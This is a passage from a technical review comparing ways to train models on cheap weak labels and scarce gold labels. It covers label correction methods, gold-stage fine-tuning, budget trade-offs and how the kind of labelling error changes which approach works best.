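Solving this exactly would mean training the main model to completion after every change to the corrector, so MLC, like L2R, uses a trial update instead. Suppose the corrector leaves the small model's approvals of long answers unchanged. A training step on those labels makes the main model more likely to accept a long, inaccurate answer in the gold set, which raises the gold loss. MLC then uses the gradient of that loss to update the corrector so that such approvals get a lower probability.

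One step may be too short to show a correction's effect, so Zheng and colleagues look several steps ahead (five in their main experiments). They approximate the combined gradient to avoid storing a copy of the model for each step. Looking further ahead made little difference at low noise but improved accuracy when more than 60% of labels were corrupted. They also split each gold batch, using one part to evaluate the corrector and the other to train the main model directly.

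Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four text datasets with 100 gold labels per class, and averaged accuracy over two kinds of artificial noise and ten noise levels. Their method, MLC, beat Gold Loss Correction by 0.9 to 5.7 points and Meta-Weight-Net by 9 to 14. On CIFAR-10, its lead over Gold Loss Correction was only 0.2 points. The large margins over Meta-Weight-Net are partly due to the inclusion of noise levels at which most labels were wrong. At those levels, a reweighting method has few correct labels to favour, while a corrector can still learn that examples labelled "cat" are usually dogs.

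MLC needs gold labels throughout training, and later researchers have tried to remove that need. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) evaluates corrections on held-out noisy labels and reaches 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. Like early stopping on weak labels, this approach is more likely to work for random errors than for systematic ones, because noisy validation labels would favour a corrector that leaves systematic errors in place.

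Zheng and colleagues did not compare MLC with a gold stage, though their one test on naturally occurring errors suggests that they should have. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs, MLC scored 75.8% with about 50,000 gold labels, while Gold Loss Correction and Meta-Weight-Net both scored 73.7%. Patrini and colleagues had already reached 75.2% by training the same type of network on the gold labels alone.

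### How much of the gain survives a gold stage

If a gold stage follows, correction loses most of its advantage. The clearest evidence comes from Clothing1M, because so many researchers have used it. The dataset contains web photographs in 14 classes, such as T-shirts and vests, and about 61% of its weak labels are right. Each result below comes from a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

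Patrini and colleagues trained on the weak labels with and without forward correction, estimating the noise matrix from gold photographs that also had weak labels. Correction raised accuracy from 68.94% to 69.84%. Fine-tuning the corrected network on the 50,000 gold photographs then raised it to 80.38%, compared with 75.19% for training on gold alone, which shows that the weak labels were useful. To save time, they didn't fine-tune the uncorrected network, so we can't tell whether correction contributed to that gain.

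Three other methods limit the effect of unreliable labels. *CleanNet* (2017) uses human checks to learn how well a photograph matches its label, then weights the photograph by that match. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) drops photographs whose loss is as high as a random label would produce. *A Semi-Supervised Two-Stage Approach to Learning from Noisy Labels* (2018) keeps only the labels that appear reliable and treats the remaining photographs as unlabelled.

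| Treatment of the weak labels | Accuracy before the gold stage | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels not used | – | 75.19 |
| No correction | 68.94 | Not run |
| Forward correction | 69.84 | 80.38 |
| Filtering by loss | 73.5 | 80.3 |
| Reweighting | 74.69 | 79.90 |
| Trusted labels only | 77.34 | 80.44 |
| Trusted labels only, with gold labels added | 79.38 | 80.53 |

Before the gold stage, the treated networks' scores differ by up to 9.5 points. Afterwards, they differ by at most 0.7 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points on the test set of 10,000 photographs. Forward correction started less than a point above no correction but finished level with methods that started much higher. The uncorrected network probably wouldn't finish far behind either, although none of these papers reports that result.

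Later work followed the same pattern. In *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels* (2019), every method allowed to train on the gold photographs ends with plain fine-tuning on them. The method in *Ensemble Learning with Manifold-Based Data Splitting for Noisy Label Correction* (2021) has the highest accuracy of those the paper compares on weak labels alone, 75.17%. After the gold stage, its accuracy is only comparable to Deep Self-Learning's.

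Clothing1M has about 3,600 gold photographs per class, while the company has 50 gold labels. Correction may have little to add on Clothing1M because there is already so much gold data.

### Correction and a gold stage on shopping queries

In *Named Entity Recognition with Small Strongly Labeled and Large Weakly Labeled Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison missing from Clothing1M. Their main task was to find brands, product types and other attributes in queries to a shopping website. They had 187,000 gold queries and 22 million weak ones. They made the weak labels by matching words in each query to the listed attributes of the product that users clicked most often after it. About 85% of the attributes marked were right, but the method missed half of the attributes present in the queries.

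Their correction targets that weakness. They train a first model on the gold queries and use its predictions only for words the weak labeller left unmarked. This limits the harm a poor corrector can do, because it can't overwrite the labeller's attribute labels, which are the ones most likely to be right.

They combine this relabelling with a more cautious loss. Let *p* be the model's probability for the corrected labels of a query and *c* the estimated probability that those labels are right. The loss is

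$$-c \log p - (1-c)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *c*. A query with doubtful labels therefore doesn't push the model towards certainty. Jiang and colleagues estimate *c* partly from gold validation data and cap it at 0.95.

The first stage trains on weak and gold queries together, and the second trains on gold queries only. Fine-tuning on the gold queries alone gave an F1 score of 79.25%.

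| Treatment of the weak labels | Without a gold stage | With a gold stage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.81 | 79.87 |
| Missing labels filled in | 75.99 | 80.21 |
| Missing labels filled in, cautious loss | 76.21 | 80.63 |

Correction added 16.4 points without a gold stage and 0.8 points with one. Even the best corrected model did worse than a model trained only on gold labels until it also had a gold stage, so correction could not replace that stage.

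However, 0.8 points looks less trivial beside the weak data's total contribution. The 22 million weak queries improved on gold alone by 0.6 points without correction and by 1.4 with it. The difference was greater for Italian and Spanish queries, where the uncorrected weak data added about 0.1 points and the corrected data about 1.5. Across all nine datasets, including three of biomedical text, correction before a gold stage added between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

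The gains were consistent, but the weak data was sometimes useful even without correction. On one of the biomedical datasets, for recognizing disease names, training on uncorrected weak labels and then gold labels beat training on gold labels alone by 4.6 points, and correction added another 0.9. The weak labels for diseases were unusually good, with 94% of the marked names correct and 81% of all names found.

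Jiang and colleagues also found errors in the weak labels that needed no correction. In queries for Nintendo's "amiibo" figures, the weak labels marked the character's name as a colour. A model trained on these labels learned that the queries consist of a name followed by a product line, but it gave the name the wrong type. A few gold examples were enough to change the type. Jiang and colleagues argue that this was easier than learning the whole pattern from the gold queries.

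For the same reason, accuracy before the gold stage is a poor guide to which weak data to use. Removing queries with inconsistent labels raised F1 by 1.07 points before the gold stage but lowered it by 0.18 points afterwards. Adding more weak queries lowered the score before the gold stage but raised it afterwards.

These gold sets are all large by the company's standards. With 1% of the gold queries, about 1,900, the full method beat training on gold alone by 2.3 points. Jiang and colleagues did not run the sequence without correction at that size, so we don't know how much of the gain came from correction.

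### Two rounds of correction on Thai text

The Thai segmentation study also combined correction with a gold stage. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues corrected the language model's labels in two rounds, using the same 1,484 human-labelled sentences each time. They used another 768 for validation, for a total of 2,252 gold-labelled sentences.

The first round needed no training. The researchers listed the Thai strings that appeared at least twice in the gold sentences and always had the same divisions, then applied those divisions throughout the weak corpus. They also enforced some of the written annotation rules, such as keeping "COVID-19" in one piece. This round added about 558,000 boundaries and removed about 116,000.

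The second round extended the corrections to strings that the gold sentences did not contain. The researchers trained a network on the labels from the first round, fine-tuned it on the gold sentences and used it to divide the corpus again. They accepted its changes only between two Thai letters, because the network could learn little about other text from the gold sentences.

The table gives F1 on the validation sentences for each version of the weak labels.

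| Final stage | Uncorrected labels | Labels after round 1 | Labels after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9772 | 0.9916 | 0.9955 |
| Gold only | 0.9971 | 0.9970 | 0.9974 |
| Half gold, half weak | 0.9928 | 0.9957 | 0.9972 |

Without a gold stage, the two rounds removed 80% of the shortfall from a perfect F1 score of 1. After a gold-only stage, they removed only about 10% of the remaining shortfall. The first round raised the weak-stage score by 0.0144 but lowered the final score by 0.0001.

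The score of 0.9955 also overstates what correction achieved alone, because the network that relabelled the corpus in the second round had already been through a gold stage. That combination scores 0.9970 in the table, and training a new network on the relabelled corpus lost some of that accuracy. If only the score on these sentences had mattered, the researchers could have kept the network that did the relabelling.

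The "COVID-19" problem described earlier gave them a reason to go on. After the first round, 1,088 of the term's 1,115 occurrences in the corpus were in one piece. Knowledge of how to treat the term came from the annotation rules and not from any gold sentence, so the network could keep it only if the corrected weak labels stayed in training until the end.

The researchers therefore drew half of each fine-tuning batch from the corrected corpus. Their rule was to use the larger share of weak data if it lowered F1 by no more than 0.0005, and only the second-round labels met that condition.

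They then tested the released network on 2,000 documents about finance, law, medicine and retail, a different kind of text from the gold sentences. A network trained on the uncorrected labels scored 0.962, the same as the language model that produced those labels. The released network, whose final stage used all 2,252 gold sentences, scored 0.992.

The improvement depended on the gold labels. The best network trained with only rules and self-training found 96.5% of the boundaries in these documents, compared with 99.3% for the released network. But the researchers didn't test a network trained on uncorrected labels and then on gold sentences, so we can't tell how much of the 0.030 gain came from correction and how much from the gold stage. Correction should matter most on new kinds of text, because they contain more of the patterns that the gold set lacks.

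## How the size of the gold budget changes the ranking

The arguments for a gold stage and for noise correction both depend on how many gold labels a developer has. With five per class, there is little to fine-tune on, so most of the model's accuracy has to come from the weak labels. With 5,000 per class, the weak labels may not be worth using, which is the basis for a third position that the whole budget should go to gold labels.

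### The case for buying only gold labels

Supporters of training on gold labels alone argue that more gold labels keep lowering a model's error. A model trained mainly on weak labels may become somewhat more accurate than the labeller, but more labels with the same systematic errors won't improve it much further. A developer who buys only gold labels also has no labeller to build, no correction method to choose and only one stage of training to tune. Pretraining has strengthened their case, because pretrained models need far fewer examples to learn a task.

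Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, put the argument into a formula. Training on *n* gold labels leaves an error of $\alpha/n^{\beta}$ above the lowest error possible, where α is larger for harder tasks and β describes how quickly extra labels help. Training mainly on weak labels leaves an error of at least δ, which depends on the labeller's systematic mistakes. Gold alone catches up when the two errors are equal:

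$$n^* = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose α = 2 and β = 0.5. Then 100 gold labels bring the error down to 20%, the error rate of the company's small model, so the crossover point is 100 labels. A labeller with half as many errors would raise it to 400. However, the formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because β ranged from 0.13 to 4 when Xu and colleagues fitted it to their own experiments.

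The experiments used three kinds of medical image: tissue slides that may contain cancer (two classes), skin lesions (eight classes) and chest X-rays (15 classes, several of which can apply at once). The weak labels came from BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions. The students were image networks, most pretrained on ImageNet. They were trained either on gold labels alone or on gold and weak labels pooled. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the classes. The tissue column uses 50,000 weak labels and the others use 5,000.

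| Gold labels | Tissue, gold alone | Tissue, mixed | Skin, gold alone | Skin, mixed | X-rays, gold alone | X-rays, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.584 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.622 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.656 | 0.604 | 0.539 | 0.620 |
| 500 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.812 | 0.672 | 0.641 | 0.626 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.733 | 0.673 | 0.628 |
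| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 | – | – | 0.746 | 0.671 |

The crossover point was about 100 gold labels for tissue, 20 to 50 for skin and 250 to 500 for X-rays. Beyond it, adding the weak labels lowered the student's score a lot, largely because the two sets were pooled. A hundred gold labels make up only 0.2% of a training set with 50,000 weak ones, so the student's score stayed close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. A final stage of training on gold labels should undo many of the labeller's mistakes, but Xu and colleagues didn't run one. Their results are strong evidence for training on gold labels alone over mixing, but little evidence on whether gold alone beats training on weak labels and then gold.

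On the skin images, they tested two ways to make training less sensitive to wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy limits the penalty from any single label, and in co-teaching, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other. With 1,000 gold labels, these methods raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.731 and 0.755 respectively, still well below the 0.854 for gold alone. The crossover point didn't move. Neither method uses gold labels to correct the weak ones, so this experiment did not test joint correction.

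The effect of weak labels on X-ray results also varied widely by class. They still helped on pneumonia with 5,000 gold labels, but hurt on "No Finding", the label for a healthy patient, with only 50. The researchers used BiomedCLIP's score for how abnormal each X-ray looked as the weak label for all 15 classes, including "No Finding", where a high score should count against the label. More than half of the X-rays belong to that class. The average still improved by 0.09 at 50 gold labels, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the harm to "No Finding".

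Xu and colleagues propose training on gold labels alone first, then adding the weak labels only if the labeller, or a model trained almost entirely on its labels, scores higher than the gold-only model on the same gold validation examples. This rule correctly predicted whether adding weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 combinations of dataset, network, labeller and label counts, including all 30 where the difference was statistically clear. The company could try it, but with 50 validation answers, only a large difference in scores would be conclusive.

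### What to buy with a fixed budget

In those experiments, weak labels cost nothing. Mallen and Belrose instead priced gold labels at one dollar and weak labels at ten cents, so buying weak labels left less money for gold ones. Their weak labeller was the language model Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and their student was the larger Llama-3 8B. For each budget, they tried different ways of dividing the money and used sequential training on the labels it bought.

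With a budget of up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. The developer couldn't afford enough labels of either kind for training to level off, and ten weak labels improved the model more than one gold label did. Between $256 and $512, in the mixed regime, buying some of each worked best. The developer could afford enough weak labels for their benefit to level off, and after that a dollar spent on gold labels raised accuracy more than a dollar spent on weak ones. From $1,024, in the quality-dominant regime, buying only gold labels worked best because the developer could afford enough of them to train almost to convergence.

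Those boundaries come from an average over five datasets. The next table shows the average over three of them, HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. The model has to judge whether a proposed answer is right, so guessing would score 50%.

Mallen and Belrose report the best division as a share of labels. If *w* is the weak share and *B* the budget, the number of labels is

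$$N = \frac{B}{0.1\,w + (1-w)}$$

With a budget of $257, the best mix was 90% weak labels, or about 1,220 weak labels and 135 gold ones, which split the money almost evenly. At $1,025, the best mix was 30% weak labels, or about 420 weak labels and 980 gold ones, and only 4% of the money went to weak labels.

| Budget | Best purchase for sequential training | Sequential training | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertain examples chosen for gold labels | Gold alone |
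|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 weak | 60% | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| $65 | 650 weak | 70% | 75% | 70% | At most 56% |
| $257 | 1,220 weak, 135 gold | 77% | 77% | 79% | At most 63% |
| $1,025 | 420 weak, 980 gold | 82% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| $4,097 | 4,097 gold | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% |

The last column comes from a second run of the comparison, with weak labels priced at fifty cents. Where gold alone was the best purchase in that run, the column shows its accuracy. Elsewhere, gold alone could have been at most as accurate as the best purchase. Most figures have a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points across three runs.

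At $257, the combination beat gold alone by at least 14 points with only about half as many gold labels. At $1,025, its lead was 2 points, which is within the error. The split between weak and gold labels also mattered little at that budget. When Mallen and Belrose chose uncertain examples for gold labelling, the best split was about 4,860 weak labels and 540 gold ones. That mixture is very different from the one in the table, but it also scored 82%.

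The price of weak labels matters most in the middle of the budget range. At fifty cents per weak label, sequential training reached at most 63% with $257, and with $1,025 it was best to buy only gold labels. With labels from Qwen-1.5 4B, a better labeller, weak labels alone were more effective and combining them with gold labels helped less.

The prices apply to a developer who hasn't yet bought any labels. The company already has its 10,000 weak labels, so using them takes no money away from gold labels, and it only needs to know whether they improve the model. These results suggest that the weak labels could help a lot with 100 gold labels, if the task is as hard for the large model as these common-sense questions were for Llama-3 8B. The prices also leave out the cost of the correct labels used to train the small model. There were 8,000 of these, nearly twice the 4,097 gold labels that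 made weak ones unnecessary.

### Prompts and the choice of examples

A pretrained model may already be able to do a task and only need to be shown which task is wanted. Mallen and Belrose did this by putting two labelled examples before every question, in both training and testing. The gain was 5 points at a budget of $65, nothing at $257, and 1 to 3 points at the other budgets. The examples in the prompt had weak labels. Label quality hardly mattered for these examples, but it mattered a lot for the fine-tuning data.

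Prompting also helped gold alone more than it helped the combination. At $257, gold alone with two examples in the prompt scored 73%, compared with 77% for the combination with the same prompt. The gold-alone score has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the true gap could be much larger or zero. Still, part of the weak labels' benefit at that budget seems to have come from showing the model what the task was, which a prompt can do at almost no cost.

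With a very small budget, prompting can replace training. A model with no fine-tuning scored 58% for $5 when given weakly labelled examples in its prompt, but spending more did not improve the score.

Choosing uncertain examples for gold labelling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, a budget at which the developer can afford only a few gold labels. It made no difference at larger budgets. At smaller ones, the best purchase included no gold labels, so there were no examples to choose. A third idea, from work on weak-to-strong generalization, was to add a loss term that rewards the student for being confident even when it disagrees with the weak labels. This did no better than ordinary sequential training at any of these budgets.

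### Larger models need fewer gold labels

Mallen and Belrose tested whether the three regimes depend on the size of the student by repeating the experiment with Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and 70.2% of them were correct.

Gold sets of 256 and 1,024 examples brought out most of the 70B model's knowledge but did not reliably bring out the 8B model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Mallen and Belrose couldn't find a gold set small enough for weak labels to help GPT-4o-mini.

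This is the best evidence in their paper for buying only gold labels, but the comparison with GPT-4o-mini is loose. The Llama models started with a new, randomly initialized output layer, while GPT-4o-mini kept its existing one. GPT-4o-mini had also been trained further after pretraining, and that training may have made exam questions especially easy for it. OpenAI's service didn't allow early stopping, so none of the models in this test were trained with early stopping.

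Models have improved a lot since 2024, and on tasks they already do well, the crossover point may now be only a handful of gold labels. This doesn't apply to tasks that require knowledge the model never acquired. If a correct answer depends on a company's refund policy, ten examples can show the large model what kind of judgement to make, but they can't teach it the policy. Weak labels from a small model that had learned the policy might still help.

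### Correction methods at 20 to 50 gold labels per class

None of the experiments above included loss correction or weights learned from gold labels. *WALNUT* (Zheng, Shu and colleagues, 2021) compared both with training on gold labels alone, using a single gold budget for each of eight language tasks. In four tasks, models classify documents by topic or sentiment, or detect fake news. In the other four, they find names or other terms in text. The weak labels came from existing hand-written rules. Each task has 20 to 50 gold labels per class, or 40 to 360 in total, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five different gold sets.

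The table gives average F1 over the eight tasks. The loss correction method is Gold Loss Correction, the reweighting method is Meta-Weight-Net, and the relabelling method is MLC, which ran out of memory on the two largest models. For mixing, the researchers used Snorkel, a program that estimates how reliable each rule is, to combine the rules' votes.

| Model | Gold alone | Mixing | Loss correction | Reweighting | Relabelling |
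|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 64.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.6 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| BERT-large | 65.8 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 64.7 | – |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.4 | 68.8 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.1 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 65.5 | – |

With the weaker models, almost any use of the weak labels beat gold alone. With RoBERTa-base, only loss correction did. With RoBERTa-large, the strongest model tested, gold alone beat everything else by 5 points or more. Zheng and colleagues had chosen gold sets small enough for weak labels to help, but they based the sizes on a small network with no pretrained language model.

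Model size alone doesn't explain the change, because BERT-large is about as big as RoBERTa-large and loss correction still raised its score by 4 points. The main difference is that RoBERTa learned from much more text. This fits with what Zhu and colleagues found, that more pretraining makes a model less dependent on good labels. Zheng and colleagues warn that RoBERTa-large's scores varied a lot between gold sets, so its average is less reliable than the others.

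On restaurant reviews from Yelp, RoBERTa-large scored 84.8 after training on 40 gold labels. Adding about 11,000 weak labels lowered its score to 66.5, close to the 65.9 that the rules scored by themselves. Loss correction did little better, at 68.7. This is the same failure as in the medical images, and again nobody tried a gold stage.

Loss correction helped much more on the tasks of finding names and terms than on the document tasks. Averaged over all the models tested, it scored 65.3 on the four name-finding tasks, compared with 60.3 for gold alone and 59.7 for mixing. On the four document tasks it scored 68.6, about the same as gold alone and over 4 points below mixing. Even RoBERTa-large gained from it on three of the four name-finding tasks, by up to 8 points, but on the fourth, a set of news stories, its score fell from 76.4 to 56.7. Reweighting and relabelling were usually worse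 than loss correction, and the gold sets may have been too small to learn weights or new labels from.

*WALNUT* also supplies between 99 and 12,000 gold validation labels per task. For most tasks, this validation set is far larger than the gold training set, so any method that needs it for tuning has a much larger gold budget than 20 to 50 labels per class.

### Tasks where the crossover point is above 1,000

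The results so far cast serious doubt on using weak labels with a strong model. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) replies that earlier benchmarks understated the usefulness of weak labels because the tasks were too easy and the labelling rules were poor. The paper introduces BoxWRENCH, a set of harder tasks with more carefully written rules, and reports how many gold labels it takes for training on gold alone to match sequential training. This makes it a fairer test of sequential training than the comparisons with mixing.

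On four of six older WRENCH tasks, training on gold labels alone needed fewer than 200 labels to catch up. On two of the new tasks, Amazon31 and Banking77, it needed more than 1,000. On Claude9, which uses legal text, it never caught up, even with all the available gold labels, though fewer were available.

The number of classes accounts for some of the difference. Banking77 has 77 classes and Amazon31 has 31, while the older tasks have between 2 and 10. A thousand labels spread evenly gives about 13 per class on Banking77 and 32 on Amazon31, whereas just 200 labels would give 100 per class on film reviews, which have two classes. The new results are therefore consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that weak labels added less than a point on most older tasks at 50 gold labels per class. A developer with 77 classes would need 3,850 gold labels to reach that level and may never be able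 to afford them.

Better labelling rules also raised the crossover point considerably, as the formula from Xu and colleagues predicts. This weakens any general claim that weak labels are useless beyond a certain number of gold ones, since that number depends on how carefully the weak labels were made. But writing careful rules takes an expert's time, which could have been spent on gold labels instead, and a crossover point counted in gold labels doesn't include that time.

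Better rules helped more than more elaborate training on the weak labels. Neither COSINE, the self-training method described earlier, nor ARS2, which selects weak examples that look reliable, consistently beat ordinary training on a majority vote of the rules. The reply and the paper it answers both favour simple training on weak labels, but they differ over how useful those labels are.

*Snorkel DryBell* (2018) reported very high crossover points at Google. Matching weak supervision took about 12,000 hand-labelled examples on one classification task and about 80,000 on another. The weakly supervised product classifier had learned from 6.5 million unlabelled examples. These results come from an earlier generation of models, and a pretrained model would probably need far fewer gold labels, but they show how useful weak labels can be when there are millions of them.

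Preference data is a more recent example of a task with a high crossover point. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) applies relabelling where there are no existing weak labels to replace. It uses 500 gold labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe then labels up to 50,000 more pairs of answers, and the language model trains on those.

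On a widely used dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the probe was right only 57% to 62% of the time, though human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. Training on the probe's labels still consistently beat training directly on the 500 gold labels. The only labels bought for this method are also gold, so the result is evidence against fine-tuning on gold labels directly rather than against buying only gold labels. It suggests that when the labels capture something subtle and there are only 500 of them, it can be better to use them to label a larger dataset. The pipeline has no gold stage after training on the probe's labels, so the result doesn't show whether adding one would help.

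*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trains a model to predict people's preferences between pieces of generated music, first on weak, machine-made labels and then on about 3,500 gold labels from people. Results generally improved as the number of weak labels rose from 4,000 to 110,000. The paper's rule of thumb is more than ten weak labels for every gold one. The company has a hundred for each, so it is unlikely to be short of weak labels.

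### The ranking by number of gold labels per class

The number of gold labels per class predicts the ranking better than the total does, but it doesn't fully determine it. On the common-sense tasks, weak labels were still very useful with over 100 gold labels per class. With 20 per class, mixing in weak labels raised RoBERTa-large's score on film reviews from 69.1 to 77.4 but lowered it on restaurant reviews. The table lists the methods researchers have compared in each range.

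| Gold labels per class | Methods compared | Which did best |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Gold alone, weak labels alone, mixing and self-training, in separate studies | Methods that use weak labels, often by a wide margin. For tissue slides, mixing led by 0.27 in AUROC at 5 per class |
| 10 to 50 | Gold alone, mixing, loss correction, reweighting and relabelling (Zheng and colleagues) | Loss correction on average with BERT and RoBERTa-base, gold alone with RoBERTa-large |
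| 10 to 50 | Gold alone and the sequence (*Stronger Than You Think*) | The sequence, at up to 13 per class on Banking77 and 32 on Amazon31 |
| 50 | Gold alone, the sequence, and reweighting or self-training before a gold stage (Zhu and colleagues) | The plain sequence matched or beat the others, but led gold alone by less than a point on six of eight tasks |
| About 130 | Gold alone and the sequence, at equal cost (Mallen and Belrose) | The sequence, by at least 14 points, or by 4 with examples in the prompt |
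| About 500 | Gold alone and the sequence, at equal cost (Mallen and Belrose) | The sequence, by 1 or 2 points, which is within the error |
| About 500 | Gold alone and mixing, for tissue slides (Xu and colleagues) | Gold alone, by 0.08 in AUROC |
| 2,000 or more | Gold alone and the sequence, at equal cost (Mallen and Belrose) | Gold alone |
| 2,000 or more | Gold alone, and loss correction before a gold stage, on clothing photographs (Patrini and colleagues) | Correction and a gold stage, by 5 points |

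The last two rows differ partly because of cost. Mallen and Belrose had to give up gold labels to buy weak ones, while Patrini and colleagues had a million free weak labels to add to a fixed gold set. Weak labels can remain useful when they are free, well past the point where they are worth buying.

The largest gap in the evidence is the comparison between sequential training and joint correction. Neither Mallen and Belrose nor *Stronger Than You Think* tested loss correction, or weights learned from gold labels, at different gold budgets. Zheng and colleagues tested both, but at one budget per task and without sequential training. Ren and colleagues varied the number of gold images for L2R and found that fine-tuning caught up at about 1,000, or 100 per class, but their network had no pretraining. None of these experiments shows whether correcting the weak labels before a gold stage beats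 leaving them uncorrected for a pretrained model with 10 gold labels per class. Correction should have the most room to help at that budget, because so few gold examples can undo only some of the labeller's mistakes, but the estimates it relies on are also least accurate there.

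## How the kind of error in the weak labels changes the ranking

With the same gold budget, joint correction can work better on one set of weak labels and sequential training on another set of equal accuracy. Much depends on whether the errors cancel out when a model averages over many labels. The effect is easiest to see in a simple calculation, where the company wants to know only what share of its answers are accurate and has an unlimited supply of weak labels and *m* gold ones.

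### Estimating a single share

Suppose the true share of accurate answers is 50% and the small model wrongly labels 20% of all answers as accurate, as in the long-answer example. The weak labels then put the share at 70%, a bias *b* of 0.2 that more weak labels would not reduce. The average of the gold labels has no bias but has a variance *v* of 0.25/*m*.

In this problem, sequential training is a form of shrinkage, which pulls the gold estimate towards the weak one. Start from the weak estimate and take gradient steps that reduce the squared error on the gold labels. Each step closes a fixed fraction η of the remaining distance to the gold average, so after *t* steps the estimate is

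$$w \cdot \text{gold} + (1-w)\cdot \text{weak}, \qquad w = 1-(1-\eta)^t$$

Its mean squared error is $w^2 v + (1-w)^2 b^2$. A short gold stage leaves too much of the weak labels' bias, and a long one lets in too much of the gold labels' noise. The best weight is $w = b^2/(b^2+v)$, which gives an error of

$$\frac{b^2 v}{b^2+v}$$

The additive correction described earlier takes the weak average and adds the mean difference between the gold and weak labels on the gold examples. It is unbiased, and its error is Var(*y* − *ỹ*)/*m*, where *y* is the gold label and *ỹ* the weak one. Here the difference is −1 for 20% of answers and 0 for the others, so the error is 0.16/*m*.

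| Gold labels | Gold alone | Weak labels alone | Best shrinkage | Additive correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 11 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |

With 5 gold labels, the correction is so noisy that it does worse than shrinkage. The two methods have the same error at about 11 gold labels. With 100, the best shrinkage puts 94% of its weight on the gold labels and gains almost nothing from the weak ones, while correction still lowers the error by about a third.

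That number changes a lot if the error rate stays at 20% and only the direction of the errors changes. The second row below shows the lenient labeller from earlier sections.

| Inaccurate answers marked accurate (share of all answers) | Accurate answers marked inaccurate (share of all answers) | Bias | Error of the correction | Gold labels at which correction draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.16/*m* | 11 |
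| 18% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.17/*m* | 23 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.19/*m* | 79 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.20/*m* | Never |

In the last row, the errors cancel and the weak estimate is exactly right, so the best shrinkage ignores the gold labels and correction only adds variance. The errors cancel only because the true share is 50%. If only 10% of answers were accurate and the small model mislabelled 20% of each class, the weak estimate would be 26%. Correction would remove that bias, but its error of 0.17/*m* would be nearly twice the 0.09/*m* from using the gold labels alone.

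The comparison favors shrinkage because it assumes that the developer knows the best weight. That weight depends on the bias, which the developer has to estimate from the gold labels. With 100 gold labels, a developer who guessed a bias of 0.1 when the true bias was 0.2 would put 80% of the weight on the gold labels. The error would be 0.0032, which is higher than the error from ignoring the weak labels.

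Unlike a mean, a network makes a separate prediction for each kind of input it can recognise, so label errors have to average out within each kind, not just across the whole dataset. If a small model accepted 1,000 long, inaccurate answers and rejected 1,000 short, accurate ones, it would accept the right share of answers overall, but a large model trained on its labels could learn both mistakes.

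### What the gold stage has to change

Random errors average out. If the small model mislabels 20% of answers at random, a large model trained on enough of its labels learns to assign accurate answers an 80% probability of being accurate and inaccurate ones a 20% probability. These probabilities are too close to 50%, but a 50% cutoff still separates accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

The first update of the gold stage shows how the three kinds of error differ. With cross-entropy loss, each gold example pushes the model's output by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. The table gives the total push from the company's 100 gold answers, 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate, assuming the large model can distinguish the relevant kinds of answer.

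| Errors in the weak labels | Predictions after the weak stage | Total push | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% for accurate answers, 20% for inaccurate ones | 20 | 10 upwards on accurate answers, 10 downwards on inaccurate ones |
| Class-conditional (the lenient labeller) | 96% for accurate answers, 36% for inaccurate ones | 20 | 2 upwards on accurate answers, 18 downwards on inaccurate ones |
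| Systematic (long answers) | 99% for every long answer, 99% or 1%, correctly, for short ones | 20.6 | 19.8 downwards on the 20 long, inaccurate answers |

The total push from the gold labels is almost the same for all three kinds of error. With random errors, the push makes the model more confident but changes no decisions, so the gold stage has little to fix. With class-conditional errors, most of the push is in one direction, and the model can absorb much of it by lowering all its predictions together. With systematic errors, 96% of the push comes from the 20 answers whose gold labels contradict the weak ones. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a gold stage works less well when too many of its labels agree with the weak labels.

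Random and consistent errors affect language models differently even without a gold stage. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

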